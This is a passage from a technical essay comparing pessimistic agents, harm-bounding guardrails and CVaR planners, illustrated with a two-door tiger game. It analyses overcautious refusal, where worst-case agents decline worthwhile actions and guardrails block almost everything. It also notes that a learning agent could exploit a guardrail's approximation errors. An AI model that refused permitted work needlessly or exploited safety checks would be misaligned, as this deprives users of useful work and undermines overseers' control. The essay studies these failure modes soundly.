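Without a mentor, such an agent can be less careful than a Bayes-optimal one. In the two-door game with $\beta=0.95$, the probability of the most likely model alone exceeds the threshold, so the agent ignores the possibility that the tiger is on the right and opens that door immediately. With $\beta=0.99$, it keeps both models and listens, but after one reassuring sound it drops the dangerous model and opens the door. That gives an expected return of about −9, compared with 5.1 for the best policy. The agent waits for a lead of three only if $\beta$ is between about 0.9997 and 0.9999. The size of the loss doesn't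 affect which models the agent keeps, so the designer has to allow for it when choosing $\beta$.

Cohen and Hutter prove a strong guarantee for $\beta$ close enough to 1. Let $E$ be any event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. Consider a model that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever, and let $w_E$ be the agent's initial probability for that model. The chance that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

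$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

The proof relies on the catastrophe model and the true model making the same predictions until $E$ happens. No evidence before then can favor either model, so their relative weights stay fixed. The true model's probability is also unlikely to fall far below its starting value. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent therefore keeps the catastrophe model in its set. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

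Nobody has to describe $E$ in advance, but the agent's class of models must include both the true environment and a catastrophe model for $E$. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w_E$ is one in a million, keeping the risk of causing $E$ below 1% requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.99999999.

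The guarantee depends on finding the catastrophe model. With 10,000 draws from the belief, an agent would miss a one-in-a-million model 99% of the time. If an approximate belief gives that model no weight, the formula provides no guarantee. The paper's algorithm avoids sampling by going through the models in order of their initial probability until it has certainly covered $\beta$. It then searches every possible history up to a fixed depth, which is feasible only for very simple problems. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only for very simple model classes and offer it as an inspiration for approximations.

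The algorithm also takes a new minimum at each simulated step, so the worst model can change partway through a simulated future. In the two-door game, this would put the tiger behind whichever door the agent opened. Listening would then seem useless, although it has value under the original definition.

### Bounding the probability of harm

One system can do the planning while a guardrail just blocks dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) suggests blocking an action when a cautious estimate of its probability of harm exceeds a limit.

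Their main result covers observations that depend on one another, as an acting agent's usually do. The guardrail ranks its hypotheses by probability and keeps one if it holds at least a fraction $\theta$ of the combined probability of itself and all the more likely ones. If $\theta$ is less than $\delta$ times the initial probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following holds at every step and for every action:

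$$P(\text{harm}\mid m^*)\le \max_{m\in\mathcal K}P(\text{harm}\mid m)$$

Here $m^*$ is the true hypothesis and $\mathcal K$ is the set the guardrail keeps.

Suppose the tiger is on the right, which had an initial probability of 1%. Then 99% confidence requires $\theta$ to be below 0.0001. With $\theta$ just below that, the guardrail blocks the right door until reassuring sounds lead by three, which is also when the best policy would open it. With 95% confidence, the guardrail can allow the door at a lead of two. The match at 99% is a coincidence, because harm is a yes-or-no event in this bound, so a penalty of 10 million wouldn't change when the guardrail allows the door.

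A simpler result, for independent observations, uses the single hypothesis with the highest product of current probability and probability of harm. After enough data, that hypothesis predicts at least as much harm as the true hypothesis. In the two-door game, the safe hypothesis gives the right door no chance of harm, so the dangerous hypothesis always has the higher product. The guardrail would therefore block the door no matter how many reassuring sounds the agent heard.

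Bengio and colleagues tested both guardrails on a bandit problem with ten options. An unknown list of ten zeros and ones determined the average rewards, which gave 1,024 hypotheses, all equally likely at first. If a reward exceeded a certain level, the bandit "exploded" and the run ended. They compared the two guardrails with one that averaged the probability of harm over the belief and one that was given the true hypothesis, using 10,000 runs per setting.

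The first guardrail blocked few actions when $\theta$ was near 1, and the agent died often. When $\theta$ was near 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At values in between, it performed similarly to the guardrail based on averages, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both reward and deaths. The second guardrail was also very conservative. Since each hypothesis started with a probability of 1 in 1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing unless $\theta$ is below about 0.001. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the worst-case rule to the average at the settings where the agent remained useful.

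### Harm bounds with approximate beliefs

All these bounds assume exact probabilities and a true hypothesis with nonzero prior probability. Bengio and colleagues note that approximating the set of plausible hypotheses is much harder than approximating the belief itself. They suggest training a neural network to estimate the belief and searching directly for a cautious hypothesis. Such a search could find a dangerous hypothesis that ordinary sampling would miss. But they list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit them.

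The group's later proposals keep the Bayesian approach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for maintaining a belief over competing explanations, because a system that settles on one can be wrong and overconfident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to approximate such a belief. A guardrail uses the network to predict the harm from releasing an answer, and withholds the answer if releasing it is too much more dangerous than staying silent. The design allows for approximation errors by adding safety margins and giving no answer when uncertainty is large.

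The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty* bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favors some over others, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. *Safety from Honesty* argues that the result is small because serious harm would require the network to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and training never rewards this.

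The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computation, and a sample-based planner that misses the tiger is making that kind of mistake. The paper also measures safety against the exact Bayesian belief and leaves open whether there is enough data for that belief to reflect the danger. The predictor can refine an answer by averaging over a small set of explanations that another network proposes. If none of them includes the danger, the average could leave it out too.

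### Refusing useful actions

Worst-case agents may refuse actions that are worth taking. Rigter (2022) argues in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that methods that ignore probabilities can give up performance in nearly every case to improve a very unlikely one. Sharma and colleagues add that the worst case over a fixed set of models doesn't change when evidence only makes some of them less likely, so the agent sees no benefit in gathering such evidence.

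CVaR uses probabilities, but it can also lead an agent to refuse to play. In the betting game, RA-BAMCP with $\alpha=0.03$ finished with almost exactly the 10 units it started with, so it practically never bet, while BAMCP averaged 59.4. In the two-door game with the option to walk away for 0, playing is worth at least 5.1 on average, but an agent that applies CVaR to its total return at $\alpha=0.1$ leaves immediately because even the best plan that starts by listening averages about −1 over its worst 10% of rounds. Under RAMCP's version of CVaR, which averages out misleading sounds, waiting for a lead of four is worth about 3.2, so an agent using that version would play.

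A user may want the planner to refuse. Rigter gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but seriously harms a few, and suggests letting each patient decide how much risk to accept. This is a good defense of risk aversion as a goal, but for a user who wants probability-weighted caution, each of these refusals is still an error.

Cohen and Hutter use a mentor to limit overcaution. Their agent is likely to ask for help when the mentor seems able to earn much more reward than the agent's own worst-case plan, and it learns from the result. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of asking approaches zero. Bengio and colleagues also mention a mentor as a plausible way to limit overcaution, which their own bounds don't do. But Cohen and Hutter's proof doesn't specify how long the agent takes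 to catch up, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will do better than the mentor. If the mentor in the two-door game always walked away, the agent could do the same forever and still satisfy the theorem.
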